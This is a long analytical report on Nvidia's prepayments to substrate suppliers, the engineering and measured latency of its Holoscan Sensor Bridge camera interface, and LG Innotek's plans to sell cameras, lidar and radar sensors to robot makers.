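Nvidia's sales support Huang's claim at the Berlin conference that "Capacity is the constraint". Revenue rose by 20 percent in one quarter, and the company expects about $130 billion in the next. Customers are buying nearly everything Nvidia can ship. These deals would be much harder to defend if Nvidia had a growing stock of unsold processors.

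### Whether rivals will run short

Prepayments could hurt Nvidia's competitors if they mostly reserve capacity that already exists or that suppliers would have built anyway. They do less harm if they lead suppliers to build more than they otherwise would.

In 2026 and 2027, Nvidia's payments will probably reserve existing capacity more than they add new capacity, because few of the new lines will be open. Kinsus and SPIL have both agreed to dedicate capacity to Nvidia. Early orders from Nvidia's suppliers for scarce machines and glass cloth can also delay deliveries to a rival's suppliers.

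Nvidia's payments should add to the world's supply from 2028. Experience from running a larger Ono plant could help Ibiden serve its other customers, such as Intel. Ibiden also plans four more buildings, which suggests that it expects far more demand than the lines Nvidia has reserved can meet.

AMD has made its own investments in suppliers' capacity. Wang sees an announcement by its chief executive, Lisa Su, in Taiwan in May as a sign that the company is planning further ahead. AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own AI chips, are placing orders with substrate makers and are willing to share the risk of expansion.

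Wang reports that substrate makers can't commit all their resources to one buyer, because AI demand may remain volatile and they could end up with idle factories. This limits how far Nvidia can shut out its competitors. AMD and Broadcom will probably get substrates, but perhaps later or at a higher price than they would like. Smaller chip designers are at greater risk, because few of them can advance hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory that opens in two years.

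### The case that Nvidia is encouraging overbuilding

Doubts about the scale of AI investment grew in July 2026. *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'* (Lee, 2026) attributes them to rising public opposition to data centres in the United States and a jump in the rankings by Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model. Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, so a strong Chinese model can suggest that the industry needs fewer of these chips.

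Huang answered on 21 July that people had the logic backwards. The usual argument for this view is that better and cheaper models attract more use, and every use takes computing power. Nvidia's results since then fit that argument better than they fit the fears. According to S&P Global (2026), Nvidia forecast in August that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44 percent. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company raised its forecast again in November.

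However, these forecasts run only through Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, before most of the new substrate capacity is due. Strong sales in 2027 would show that Nvidia was right to want more substrates, but not that its suppliers will have enough customers in 2029 and 2030.

Nvidia has also promised money to its customers, which raises a concern about where the demand comes from. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in total. If $390 billion of this is for supply, about $150 billion is for customers. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $29 billion in cloud agreements, long-term data-centre leases and equity investments, along with up to $105 billion in credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

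Credit support means that Nvidia may have to pay if another company can't meet its obligations. According to GfxSpeak, this helps Nvidia secure power, capacity and customers, but increasingly exposes it to financing problems and the failure of other companies. A customer that builds a data centre with Nvidia's backing may fill it with Nvidia's processors. Those sales support the case for more substrate factories, even though Nvidia carries part of the risk behind the sales.

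Nvidia's profit is large enough that a loss on the prepayments alone would be unwelcome but far from dangerous. The company earned $65.3 billion in the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share purchases and dividends. If it stopped buying its own shares for one quarter, it could use the money to pay for several factories.

The wider commitments are a more serious concern. They equal about six quarters of profit at the current rate, and a slump that left Nvidia with unwanted parts would also reduce its profit. Some customers might need its credit support at the same time. Nvidia could probably delay or renegotiate many of its orders, since its suppliers would want to keep their largest customer, but this would shift losses to companies less able to bear them.

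Nvidia had a small version of this problem in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge after new American export rules stopped sales of its H20 processor to China. The charge covered unsold stock and parts that Nvidia had agreed to buy. The company recovered quickly because the cause was political and demand elsewhere remained strong. A general fall in AI spending would affect far more products at once.

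Costs are a more immediate concern. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the current quarter, and it has revised its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 because of rising costs, according to Shilov. Scarce parts are probably one reason costs are rising. Extra capacity should eventually make it harder for suppliers to raise prices, so Nvidia would benefit from a moderate surplus of substrates even if its suppliers would not.

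A shortage of data centres may also become the limiting factor before the new factories reach full capacity. Huang said in October that the next bottleneck would be land, power and construction. This partly supports the critics, because processors are of little use without a powered building to house them. If chip production grows faster than the number of sites, customers may delay orders even though they still want the chips.

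A delay of a year or two in building data centres could be serious for a substrate maker that has just opened an expensive line and has no guaranteed minimum order. Huang's supporters can reply that a delay is different from a collapse in demand, and that Nvidia's leases and credit support are meant to get data centres built.

Prepaying for substrates looks like a reasonable bet for Nvidia, since the sums are small and a shortage would cost it a great deal. The bet is less favourable for the suppliers, because they have to keep the factories busy for years after the prepayments run out.

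### The change of chief executive

Huang stepped down in November, a few weeks after announcing the October agreements. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. The existing contracts are with the company and do not depend on who runs it.

Nvidia has shown no sign of changing direction. Kress said on 17 November that its "roadmap is on track", and the company announced the agreements with Kinsus and SPIL the same day. In December, it announced further work with suppliers to expand US production. As finance chief, Kress was already familiar with the commitments, and Debora Shoquist still runs operations.

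Deals that Nvidia has not yet signed are less certain. A permanent chief executive might want to spend less on suppliers' factories or ask for stricter terms. This could affect the extra money Nvidia is considering for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, as well as its reported talks with AT&S, Nan Ya PCB and LIST.

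## How Holoscan Sensor Bridge moves camera data

Nvidia's collaboration with LG Innotek is based on Holoscan Sensor Bridge (HSB), which sends sensor data to GPU memory over Ethernet, the usual standard for wired computer networks. HSB could let a robot maker use longer cables than the usual camera connection allows, with a shorter, steadier delay. The two companies have announced no shared factories or prepayments.

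### The usual path of a camera frame

An image sensor collects light for a set exposure time and then reads out its pixels row by row. The readout can take most of the time between frames. Sony's IMX274, the sensor in many of Nvidia's HSB examples, needs about 15.8 milliseconds (ms) to send a 4K frame. At 60 frames a second, a new frame starts every 16.7 ms.

In most small computers for robots, the pixels then travel over MIPI CSI-2, a camera connection from the phone industry. It is fast and cheap, but its cables are usually no longer than about 30 cm. Capture hardware in the computer receives the pixels, writes them to main memory and interrupts the central processor (CPU). Driver software in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, then passes the frame to the application. Nvidia says that on its own computers this process typically involves several kernel drivers and puts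 the data in CPU memory before it reaches GPU memory.

Copying a frame from one memory to the other is fairly quick. A frame of 3 million pixels at 12 bits each is 4.5 megabytes, which a computer that copies 10 gigabytes a second can move in less than half a millisecond. On Nvidia's Jetson computers, the CPU and GPU share the same physical memory, so software can sometimes avoid the copy.

Waiting usually adds more delay. Software may hold a frame until image processing finishes on the previous one, or keep several frames in a queue. At 60 frames a second, each queued frame adds 16.7 ms.

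The wait also varies from frame to frame, which engineers call jitter. The program that handles the camera shares the CPU with other programs and may have to wait its turn. Nvidia (2026) measured this kind of delay in a tutorial on controlling a robot arm. The program reads the positions of the arm's joints 400 times a second, so it has 2.5 ms for each cycle. Keeping the program on one CPU core cut its near-worst delay (exceeded in only one cycle in 10,000) to about a fifth of its original length in C++ and about a tenth in Python. The arm had no camera, but camera software on a busy computer waits for the CPU in the same way.

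### From the sensor to the network

With HSB, the short MIPI cable ends at an interface chip beside the sensor, usually an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. *What is a Holoscan Sensor Bridge*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a two-FPGA board from the chipmaker Lattice. One FPGA receives the camera signal, and the other reformats the data and sends it through two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports. A production design could use a single FPGA.

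The FPGA divides the stream of pixels into packets and sends each one as soon as it is full, without waiting for a complete frame. Nvidia says a packet starts to go out 50 clock cycles after its last data comes in, if no other packets are waiting. At 156.25 megahertz, a clock rate that suits a 10-gigabit port, that is about a third of a microsecond (µs).

Each packet starts with a header, and Nvidia documents two main formats. The Camera over Ethernet (CoE) header is 46 bytes long and includes the sensor number, the frame number, a timestamp and the data's position within the frame. The other format is RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets a network card write incoming data straight into a computer's memory, so a RoCE header includes the memory address where the pixels should go.

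After the last pixels of a frame, the FPGA sends a short metadata packet. It contains the number of valid bytes, the time the frame's first data reached the FPGA, and a checksum the computer can use to detect damaged data. In the RoCE format, this packet also triggers an interrupt, so the CPU can start the next step.

### Timestamps and synchronisation

Timestamps are useful only if the FPGA's clock matches the computer's. The two devices synchronise their clocks with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), an industry standard. According to Nvidia, the clocks match to within 1 µs, and often to within 0.1 µs. A hand moving at one metre a second travels a thousandth of a millimetre in 1 µs, so this error is negligible for a robot.

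The larger benefit comes when a robot combines several sensors. If a camera image is 10 ms older than a lidar measurement and the software treats them as simultaneous, that hand will appear in two places a centimetre apart. With accurate timestamps, the software can match measurements from the same moment or correct for the difference.

Synchronisation also lets a program queue a change to a camera setting, such as exposure, so that it takes effect between two frames instead of halfway through an image.

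However, Nvidia's *Release Notes* (2026) describe PTP configuration after start-up as "very touchy and error-prone" in the notes for version 2.2, from August 2025.

### Direct writing into graphics memory

Nvidia lists four families of its computers that work with HSB. In the last step, only some of them can write the data directly into GPU memory.

| Computer | Main use | How the data arrives |
|---|---|---|
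| IGX | Industrial and medical equipment | A ConnectX network card writes RoCE data into GPU memory |
| DGX Spark | Desktop AI development | The same |
| Jetson AGX Thor | Humanoids and other robots | Built-in Ethernet hardware writes CoE data into memory |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Robots, an older generation | The CPU receives the data through Linux's network software |

With direct writing, pixels go into memory while the sensor is still reading out the rest of the frame, so the other rows are already there when the last one arrives. Nvidia reports CPU use below 1 percent on an IGX T5000.

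Jetson AGX Orin has no such hardware for HSB, so the CPU handles every packet, and the operating system's network software limits performance. In the notes for version 2.2, Nvidia warned that running a remote-desktop program on these computers can often cause packet loss. Lost packets show up as brief white streaks because the software fills the memory with ones before each frame, and those ones remain where pixels are missing. Robot makers can therefore use HSB cameras with Orin, but without the feature Nvidia promotes most.

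For Isaac ROS, its software for building robots, Nvidia has validated only the Jetson AGX Thor computer with the Eagle VB1940, a stereo camera from the American company Leopard Imaging, according to Nvidia's *Isaac ROS Eagle CoE Stereo Camera Setup*. Other combinations of computer and camera may work.

### What the CPU still does

Lee describes HSB as "bypassing the central processing unit". That is accurate for pixel data on a computer with the right hardware, but the CPU still does a lot of other work.

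According to Nvidia, HSB has separate paths for data and control. A program on the CPU starts a camera or changes its exposure by sending commands over Ethernet to the FPGA, which passes them to the sensor over I2C or SPI, two simple connections for configuring chips. The CPU also responds to the interrupt at the end of each frame and usually schedules the processing that follows.

Nvidia is moving some of this work to the GPU. In its example program, *IMX274 GPU-Resident Application*, the GPU checks for new frames and prepares them for display. On an IGX Orin, this took an average of 304 µs per frame over 1,673 frames, and the slowest frame took 5 µs longer than the fastest. These times don't include exposure or readout. The CPU still acknowledged interrupts and triggered display updates, although a newer Nvidia receiver removes the CPU from the receiving step.

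A robot also has to act on what it sees. In Nvidia's robot-arm tutorial, the program that calculates the force for each motor runs on the CPU, so the arm's movement can depend on the CPU's timing even if the image reaches the GPU without involving the CPU.

### What recent versions add

The newest version in Nvidia's release notes is 2.7, from July 2026, but its entry lists only the software and FPGA versions it needs. On Thor, version 2.6, released in June, added support for sensors that run at different frame rates and made it easier to receive data other than images. It also improved sub-frame processing, in which the computer starts work on the top of an image while the rest is still arriving. This could save several milliseconds of readout time if the next step doesn't need the whole image.

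On 20 October, the day LG Innotek showed its products in Berlin, Nvidia launched Holoscan 5, a new version of the software that processes the data HSB delivers. Nvidia's *Introducing Holoscan 5* (2026) presents Jetson, HSB and this software as parts of one design. The new version adds robot control, so developers can use the same software for cameras and motors.

### How much data four cameras produce

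Suppose that a camera has 3 million pixels, like the modules LG Innotek showed, and sends 12 bits per pixel at 60 frames a second:

3,000,000 × 12 × 60 = 2,160,000,000 bits a second, or 2.16 gigabits a second (Gb/s)

Before packet overhead, four such cameras produce 8.64 Gb/s, which seems to fit a 10-gigabit port. If each packet carries 1,400 bytes of pixels, overhead from the CoE header, the Ethernet checksum and the required gap between packets adds about 70 bytes, or 5 percent, raising the total to about 9.1 Gb/s.

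Nvidia's figures suggest leaving a larger margin. A 4K camera with 10 bits per pixel and 60 frames a second produces about 5 Gb/s of pixel data, but Nvidia says to allow about 6.5 Gb/s, 30 percent more. This may be partly because the sensor sends its pixels in bursts, with pauses between frames. With the same margin, the four 3-megapixel cameras would need about 11.3 Gb/s, too much for one port. Three would need about 8.5 Gb/s.

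When a port is overloaded, HSB drops data and the computer can't reconstruct the image. The software doesn't check how much bandwidth is available, so the developer has to. A robot maker could put the fourth camera on a second port or run all four at 30 frames a second.

Faster ports would also help. In *Holoscan Sensor Bridge Supporting Thor 25GigE*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, an Nvidia employee writes that Thor can handle four 25-gigabit connections and that Lattice and Microchip, another American chipmaker, have been working on 25-gigabit bridges.

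### Measured delays

Nearly all the published measurements of HSB come from Nvidia, and they cover different parts of the path. Nvidia gives a breakdown by stage for one example program. Its *HSB Native Latency Measurement* (2026) gives the delay from camera to display for two cameras, and its product page gives a figure for the transfer alone. A forum thread, *Latency discrepancy issue between HSB document and main website*, discusses an older claim of 17 ms.

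| Camera and mode | Computer | Part of the path | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMX274, 4K, 10-bit, 60 frames a second | IGX | First data at the FPGA to the end of processing | Just under 20 ms |
| IMX274, 1080p, 60 frames a second | Not stated | Camera to display | 16.2 ms on average (14.0 to 18.8 ms) |
| VB1940, mode not stated | Not stated | Camera to display | 42.7 ms on average |
| 4K camera, 60 frames a second | IGX Orin | Light entering the camera to display | 17 ms |
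| Lattice bridge board, camera not stated | IGX T7000 | Sensor to GPU memory | 10 µs on average, with jitter of up to 44 µs |

The 10 µs figure probably describes how long each small piece of data takes to get from the bridge into GPU memory. It can't be the time for a whole image, because a 10-gigabit port can send only 12,500 bytes in 10 µs and needs more than 8 ms to send a 4K frame. Moving each piece into GPU memory adds very little delay, but a robot still has to wait for the exposure and readout.

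The first row of the table breaks down the delay. Readout takes 15.8 ms. The CPU then takes about 0.12 ms to respond to the end of the frame, the next step starts about 1 ms later, and processing takes about 2.4 ms. More than 80 percent of the delay is sensor readout, which a better connection can't remove.

In the forum thread, a developer asked why Nvidia had published both 17 ms and 19.4 ms for what looked like the same equipment. Nvidia's staff replied that the measurements were taken at different times and that the computer set-up, software and exposure could have differed. They also confirmed that the 19.4 ms figure excludes exposure time and ends when the software finishes, which may be before the image appears on screen.

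The two lowest camera-to-display figures are shorter, which is odd because they should cover more of the path. The position of the test light may explain the 16.2 ms figure. The IMX274 has a rolling shutter, which captures each row at a slightly different time, and Nvidia's instructions place the light at the lower right. Sensors normally read that corner last, so the measurement probably leaves out most of the readout.

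The VB1940 result may be more relevant to robots, because this is the camera Nvidia has validated for Isaac ROS and it has a global shutter, which captures all rows at once so that moving objects don't look slanted. Its delay is 42.7 ms, compared with 16.2 ms for the IMX274. A lower frame rate could explain much of the difference, since frames are 33 ms apart at 30 frames a second.

Independent tests are hard to find. The forum post that describes the Lattice board gives delays of about 28 ms for HSB, 34 ms for a MIPI camera and more than 50 ms for GMSL, a type of long-distance camera link, but omits the resolution, frame rate and computer model. The post also promotes an image processor called TintE, which *8MP 10G Holoscan Camera Solution for Jetson AGX Thor & Orin* identifies as a product of the camera maker e-con Systems. This looks like a vendor's test, since e-con sells HSB cameras.

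Even so, the vendor measured a smaller advantage for HSB over MIPI than the maximum Nvidia claims. Nvidia says delay can be up to 1.5 times lower than with MIPI cameras and up to five times lower than with USB cameras. In the vendor's test, MIPI took about 1.2 times as long as HSB.

### What a delay means for a moving robot

A hand moving at one metre a second travels 2 cm during a delay of 20 ms, and 4.3 cm during the VB1940's delay of 42.7 ms. The 6 ms difference between HSB and MIPI in the vendor's test equals 6 mm of movement, which could matter for catching a ball but not for carrying a box across a room.

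Delay can also make a robot unstable. Suppose a robot uses its camera to steady an arm that swings back and forth five times a second, or once every 200 ms. A good controller can usually handle a delay of 20 ms, which is a tenth of a cycle. But if the delay is 100 ms, each correction arrives when the arm is moving the other way and makes the swing worse. Engineers can avoid this by making the robot respond more gently, but then it reacts more slowly.

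A known delay does less harm than an unpredictable one because software can correct for it. If an image is 20 ms old and the hand is moving at one metre a second, the software can add 2 cm to the hand's measured position. HSB's timestamps record when each frame's first data arrived, so the software can make this correction even when the delay varies. The correction fails if the object suddenly changes direction, as a person's hand might.

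The connection is only one source of delay. If an AI model takes 100 ms to choose an action, the hand travels another 10 cm in that time, so saving 6 ms on the camera makes little difference. Faster cameras matter most for simpler programs that react many times a second.

### MIPI, GMSL and USB as alternatives

Robot makers already have several ways to connect cameras. The cable lengths below are typical values, and special cables can exceed them.

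| Connection | Typical cable length | Delay | Extra hardware and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPI | Up to about 30 cm | Low | Almost none, so it is usually the cheapest and uses the least power |
| GMSL | Up to about 15 m | Low for the link itself | A chip at each end of the cable |
| USB 3 | About 3 m | Often higher, and it varies more | A USB chip in the camera, but most computers already have ports |
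| HSB over 10-gigabit Ethernet | A few metres of simple copper cable, or hundreds of metres of optical fibre | Low | An FPGA or similar chip and a fast network port |

Few alternatives are better than MIPI when the camera sits next to the computer. But in a humanoid robot, the computer is often in the chest and the cameras are in the head and hands, so a 30 cm MIPI cable is too short.

Gigabit Multimedia Serial Link (GMSL) is probably HSB's strongest competitor there. Carmakers have used it for years, and one thin cable can carry both data and power. A chip at the far end usually converts the signal back to MIPI, so the frame still passes through the normal capture hardware and drivers. The link itself adds very little delay. The 50 ms in the vendor's test was for a system with a separate image processor, which probably caused much of the delay.

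USB cameras are easy to buy and work with almost any computer, which makes them good for prototypes. But a USB 3 port at its basic speed of 5 Gb/s can carry video from only one or at most two of the 3-megapixel cameras in the earlier example, and the CPU has to manage the transfers.

HSB makes the most sense for a robot with many different sensors far from the computer. Cameras, radar and lidar can all use the same network and software, and several sensors can share one bridge, which spreads its cost. An FPGA and a 10-gigabit port typically use a few watts, so giving every camera its own bridge would noticeably drain a robot's battery.

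Chipmakers are trying to reduce these costs. In August, Microchip (2026) released a much smaller bridge board for several cameras and said that it uses less power and costs less. *Perception Physical AI Solutions*, from the Dutch company NXP, describes replacing the FPGA in humanoid robots with NXP processors. These can process some of the data before sending it, so the robot's main computer receives less.

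### Dependence on Nvidia

Much of HSB is open. Nvidia publishes the FPGA design, and its *Holoscan Sensor Bridge* repository provides the software for the receiving computer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without a fee. Ethernet, PTP and RoCE are industry standards. A camera maker can study and change the design, and another company could in principle write software to receive the same packets on its own computers.

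HSB's main advantage, the direct path into graphics memory, requires Nvidia hardware, specifically a GPU with either a ConnectX card or the Ethernet hardware in Thor. On other computers, HSB uses ordinary network software, and the CPU has to handle the data.

Software for Thor ties developers more closely to Nvidia. The company's *Camera Software Development Solution for Jetson Thor* explains how to write camera drivers in Nvidia's framework. A robot maker that switched to a rival's computer could probably keep the lenses, sensors and cables, but it would have to replace those drivers and retest the whole system.

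Even moving between Nvidia's computers can take work. In *Enabling Zero-copy for Non-Video*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a developer designing a bridge board noted that Thor's built-in Ethernet uses CoE instead of RoCE, and asked how to send lidar and radar data through a system meant for cameras. In *Examples wanted of zero-copy DMA streaming of sensor data on Jetson Thor*, another developer had direct writing working on a server for a sensor with hundreds of signals and wanted to do the same on Thor. Version 2.6 should make such projects easier because it handles data other than images more flexibly.

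## LG Innotek's sensors for robots and its substrate business

LG Innotek has not reported selling any of its HSB cameras. It already sells other cameras to robot makers, but this business is very small compared with its smartphone business. Its substrate business is much larger than its robot camera business, and the company is trying to enter the market for AI processor substrates with customers it has not named.

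### The products shown in Berlin

The simpler of the two main products in Berlin was a 3-megapixel camera module. The main camera in a recent phone often has 48 megapixels, but a lower resolution has advantages for a robot. At 60 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, a 48-megapixel camera would produce about 35 gigabits a second, more than three 10-gigabit ports can carry. A robot also has to process each image in a fraction of a second, and many vision models first shrink their images to less than a megapixel. On a sensor of a given size, fewer pixels also means larger ones, which collect more light and work better in dim rooms.

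The other product, the multimodal vision system (MVS), combines several cameras with lidar and radar. LG Innotek has worked with all three kinds of sensor for cars, and 권 reports that the company considers combining them one of its strengths. Accounts of the display don't give the system's range, weight or power use, which are important to robot makers. 권 explains that a humanoid's cameras have to be light and use little power, and that they have to be cheap for the robot to be mass-produced.

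### What cameras, radar and lidar add

| Sensor | What it measures best | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture, writing and shape | Darkness, glare, and distance from a single image |
| Radar | Distance and speed, even through fog or dust | Fine detail |
| Lidar | The three-dimensional position of surfaces, in light or darkness | Glass, very dark surfaces, heavy rain and fog |

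Two cameras side by side can also measure distance, because a nearby object appears in a different place in each image. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *d* is the shift between the two images in pixels. An error of *e* pixels in the shift causes a distance error of about Z² × e / (f × B), which grows with the square of the distance.

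If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 10 cm apart and the software misjudges the shift by half a pixel, its distance estimate is off by 5 mm for a cup one metre away and 12.5 cm for a person five metres away. Lidar is usually accurate to a few centimetres at both distances, so it helps a robot more with walking through a warehouse than with picking something up. A robot that works at a bench may not need lidar.

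LG Innotek gets some of its lidar technology from Aeva, an American company it partnered with in July 2025. LG (2025) describes Aeva's product as "4D" lidar, which measures speed as well as position. It sends out a continuous laser beam with a changing frequency and compares the reflected light with the original. The difference in frequency depends on the object's distance and speed. LG Innotek has not said whether the system in Berlin uses this lidar.

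Combining the sensors is most useful when one of them fails. LG Innotek and Applied Intuition, an American maker of self-driving software, are collecting examples of such failures with test cars around Seoul, and plan to have about 20 vehicles in South Korea by 2028. One example 황 mentions is a black car in heavy rain. Dark paint reflects little laser light, the rain scatters some of what is left, and a camera picks up little contrast, but the car's metal body still returns a strong radar echo. Another is the glare at the end of a tunnel, which can blind a camera but has little effect on radar.

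### Aligning the sensors in space

Each sensor measures positions from its own location, so the software has to convert them to a common point of view. For a point that the lidar has measured, the conversion is

p(camera) = R × p(lidar) + t

where *R* is a rotation that accounts for the different directions in which the two sensors point, and *t* is the offset between them. The point then appears in the image at a sideways distance of f × X / Z pixels from the centre, where *X* is how far the point is to the side of the camera and *Z* is how far it is in front.

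Errors in the offset matter most at close range. With the same focal length as before, if the lidar is 10 cm to the side of the camera and the software ignores this, a point one metre away lands 100 pixels from where it should be. At ten metres, it is only 10 pixels off. A rotation error of half a degree moves a point near the centre of the image by about 9 pixels at any distance.

Engineers find the rotation and offset by calibration. They typically place a board with a known pattern where both sensors can detect it, record it in several positions, and calculate the values that make the measurements agree. A unit like the MVS could make this easier for a robot maker because, if the sensors share a rigid housing, LG Innotek can calibrate them at the factory. A hard knock or a large temperature change could still move them slightly.

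A camera in a robot's hand is harder to align because it moves relative to the head. The software has to calculate the camera's position from the angle of every joint between the head and the hand. If a shoulder sensor is wrong by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 cm away will be about 1.2 mm from its calculated position. That error is fine for lifting a box but could be too large for plugging in a small connector.

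### Aligning the sensors in time

HSB gives the sensors a shared clock, but they still measure at different moments. A camera might take 60 images a second while a lidar scans 10 times a second. Software can match each lidar point with the image closest in time, which was taken at most about 8 ms before or after it.

The robot's own movement causes a larger problem. If a robot turns its head at 90 degrees a second, the head turns 9 degrees during one lidar scan. Without a correction, the last points measured on a wall two metres away would be out of line with the first by about 30 cm. The software therefore needs to know how the head was moving when the lidar measured each point. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, can supply this information.

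LG Innotek is adding such sensors through a partnership with TDK, a Japanese component maker. According to *LG이노텍, TDK와 로봇 '눈·피부' 만든다···센싱 사업 확대* (고, 2026), the companies signed a memorandum of understanding in July 2026 and will first study how to put TDK's inertial sensors, position sensors and microphones into LG Innotek's vision modules.

### Robotic hands and the plans for 2027

Besides the planned work on humanoid vision and robotic hands, LG Innotek and Nvidia intend to develop sensors for Nvidia's next computing platforms. They plan to show the results at CES in January 2027 and at GTC 2027.

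Robot hands need touch sensors as well as cameras. As a hand closes around a cup, it hides the cup from the cameras in the robot's head, and a camera in the palm may be too close to focus. Pressure sensors can still detect whether the cup is starting to slip. LG Innotek and TDK are developing a touch-sensing module for this purpose, and 고 reports that they hope to have products in 2027. Neither company has said that the module will use HSB. It could, since recent versions of HSB handle data other than images, but touch sensors usually produce so little data that a simpler connection might be enough.

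LG Innotek's chief executive, Moon Hyuksoo, expects combining many sensors in one system to become more important in robotics, according to LG. This would benefit the company, because a complete unit should sell for much more than a camera alone.

### How LG Innotek hopes to sell the sensors

The collaboration with Nvidia has produced no reported sales so far. According to EconoTimes' *LG Innotek Plans to Expand NVIDIA Work Into Humanoid Robot Sensing* (2026), LG Innotek's announcement did not include customer commitments, order volumes, expected revenue, prices, a production schedule, development costs or contract values.

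The intended buyers are robot makers that use Nvidia's computers, so the plan doesn't require an order from Nvidia itself, which may never come. A robot maker that has already chosen Jetson Thor would have less work if the camera came with drivers and had passed tests with that computer. Nvidia would benefit too, because a wider choice of cameras makes its computers more attractive.

This plan's weakness is that other camera makers can do the same. The design of HSB is public, and smaller companies such as Leopard Imaging already sell cameras that use it. Other companies offer different kinds of camera for the same computers. For example, the Taiwanese companies oToBrite and Yuan, which also want to sell to makers of robots and driverless vehicles, have a stereo camera for Jetson Thor (Huang, 2026, *oToBrite and Yuan build robot vision chain for Nvidia platform*).

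If most cameras work with Nvidia's computers, compatibility won't be a reason to choose LG Innotek. The company will have to compete on price, quality and the ability to deliver parts in large numbers. Its experience with phones should help with all three, but only once robot makers need that many parts. A start-up that builds a few hundred robots may prefer a small supplier willing to change a design quickly.

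### Robot customers so far

The strongest evidence of demand comes from LG Innotek's plant in Paju, which began mass production for robots in July 2026. According to 권, the plant's customer is a North American start-up that has shown a development version of its humanoid, and LG Innotek is supplying tens of thousands of camera modules for that version. Each robot reportedly has five to eight modules in its head and hands.

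If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the order is enough for 2,500 to 18,000 robots. Even 2,500 is high for a development version, so the order may include spares or parts for later robots. The start-up is also preparing a model for mass production, but LG Innotek has not yet won the order for that model's cameras.

LG Innotek has not published its revenue from robots, but it must be small. Selling 90,000 modules at 100,000 won (about $73) each would bring in 9 billion won, or about 0.05 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Both the number of modules and the price are probably overestimates.

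Sales of robot parts would have to reach about 210 billion won a year to equal 1 percent of LG Innotek's 2024 sales. If each robot used eight cameras at a hypothetical price of 50,000 won each, the company would need to equip 525,000 robots a year. If each robot also had a combined sensor unit priced at 1 million won, the company would need to equip 150,000.

권 reports that robot makers aim to begin large-scale production of humanoids in 2027 or 2028, and expects fierce competition among suppliers when they do. LG Innotek already supplies other robot makers. It has also limited its risk by using an existing plant in Paju, which already made camera modules for cars and depth sensors for headsets (권, 2026, *LG이노텍, 파주서 휴머노이드 '눈' 양산…피지컬 AI 공략*). If robot makers miss their targets, much of the plant can probably keep making other products.

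The agreement with Boston Dynamics is older and better known, but it has produced fewer visible results. The two companies announced it on 12 May 2025. According to Boston Dynamics (2025), their research teams would develop a vision system that works in darkness and bad weather for Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid. heise's *Humanoid robots* noted at the time that the companies gave no completion date. In October 2026, 권 still described them as developing parts together. The Paju customer is almost certainly another company, since Boston Dynamics is more than 30 years old and belongs to a carmaker.

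Atlas could plausibly use an HSB camera, because Boston Dynamics also has a research collaboration with Nvidia. None of the three companies has announced such a camera for Atlas.

### Robotaxis as a nearer market

Driverless cars need similar sensors and are already on the road. LG Innotek supplies cameras for the robotaxis of Amazon-backed Zoox. Nam (2026) reports in *LG Innotek supplies camera modules for Zoox robotaxis* that each robotaxi has more than twice as many cameras as an ordinary car. In August, Nam also expected LG Innotek to start making camera modules for Tesla's Cybercab later that year.

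Even this market is small for a company of LG Innotek's size. 황 cites a forecast by the research firm Mordor Intelligence that the world market for combining sensor data in self-driving vehicles will grow from $5.25 billion in 2026 to $12.4 billion in 2031. The 2026 figure is only about a third more than LG Innotek's camera division sold in the third quarter. The forecast includes software, which LG Innotek may not sell, and leaves out humanoids.

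### The partnership between Nvidia and LG Group

LG Innotek's parent group could become one of its first customers for these sensors. The partnership Nvidia and LG Group announced in June 2026 included plans for several LG companies to work on robots. In Nvidia's announcement, Madison Huang wrote that LG Innotek planned to provide robot components, including sensors, "specifically optimized" for Nvidia's development tools and processors. LG Innotek also planned to work with Nvidia on components for self-driving cars. The display in Berlin four months later was the first public result of the robot part of this plan.

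LG Electronics would build the robots. It is developing CLoiD, a robot for household tasks, and training it in Nvidia's simulation software. It was also considering using Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's AI model that generates a robot's movements from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Nvidia and LG Electronics plan to develop reference robots together, whose designs other companies can build on.

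The group's plans expanded in August to include a two-legged humanoid that runs on GR00T, according to Lilly (2026) in *LG Teams With NVIDIA For AI Factory Transformation And GR00T Humanoid*. LG wants its companies to contribute parts such as motors, sensors and batteries under the slogan "One LG" (mt.co.kr, 2026). LG Innotek would be the obvious source of the robot's cameras.

An order from LG Electronics would be useful but would be weak evidence of how LG Innotek compares with its rivals, because LG Electronics is its largest shareholder. Supplying cameras for a reference robot could be worth more, because other companies that copy the design might keep the same cameras.

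### Dependence on smartphone cameras

LG Innotek has good reason to look for new markets because it depends heavily on one customer. That customer provided 14.0 trillion won of its 17.4 trillion won in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 80.4 percent, up from 78.7 percent a year earlier. The company doesn't name the customer, but 권 (2026), in *LG이노텍, 3분기 누적 애플 매출 14조 '역대 최대'…의존도 80%*, presumes it is Apple, which had a new series of iPhones and its first folding phone to launch.

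These figures imply that LG Innotek's revenue from other customers grew by about 12 percent, from 3.0 trillion to 3.4 trillion won, compared with 25 percent growth in sales to its main customer.

The figures for the third quarter, from 권 (2026), in *LG이노텍, 3분기 매출 첫 6조 돌파…영업익은 53% 감소*, show how large the camera division is:

| Division | Main products | Revenue (billion won) | Share of total | Growth in a year |
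|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical solutions | Cameras for phones and cars | 5,404 | 85% | 20.6% |
| Package solutions | Semiconductor substrates | 482 | 8% | 10.1% |
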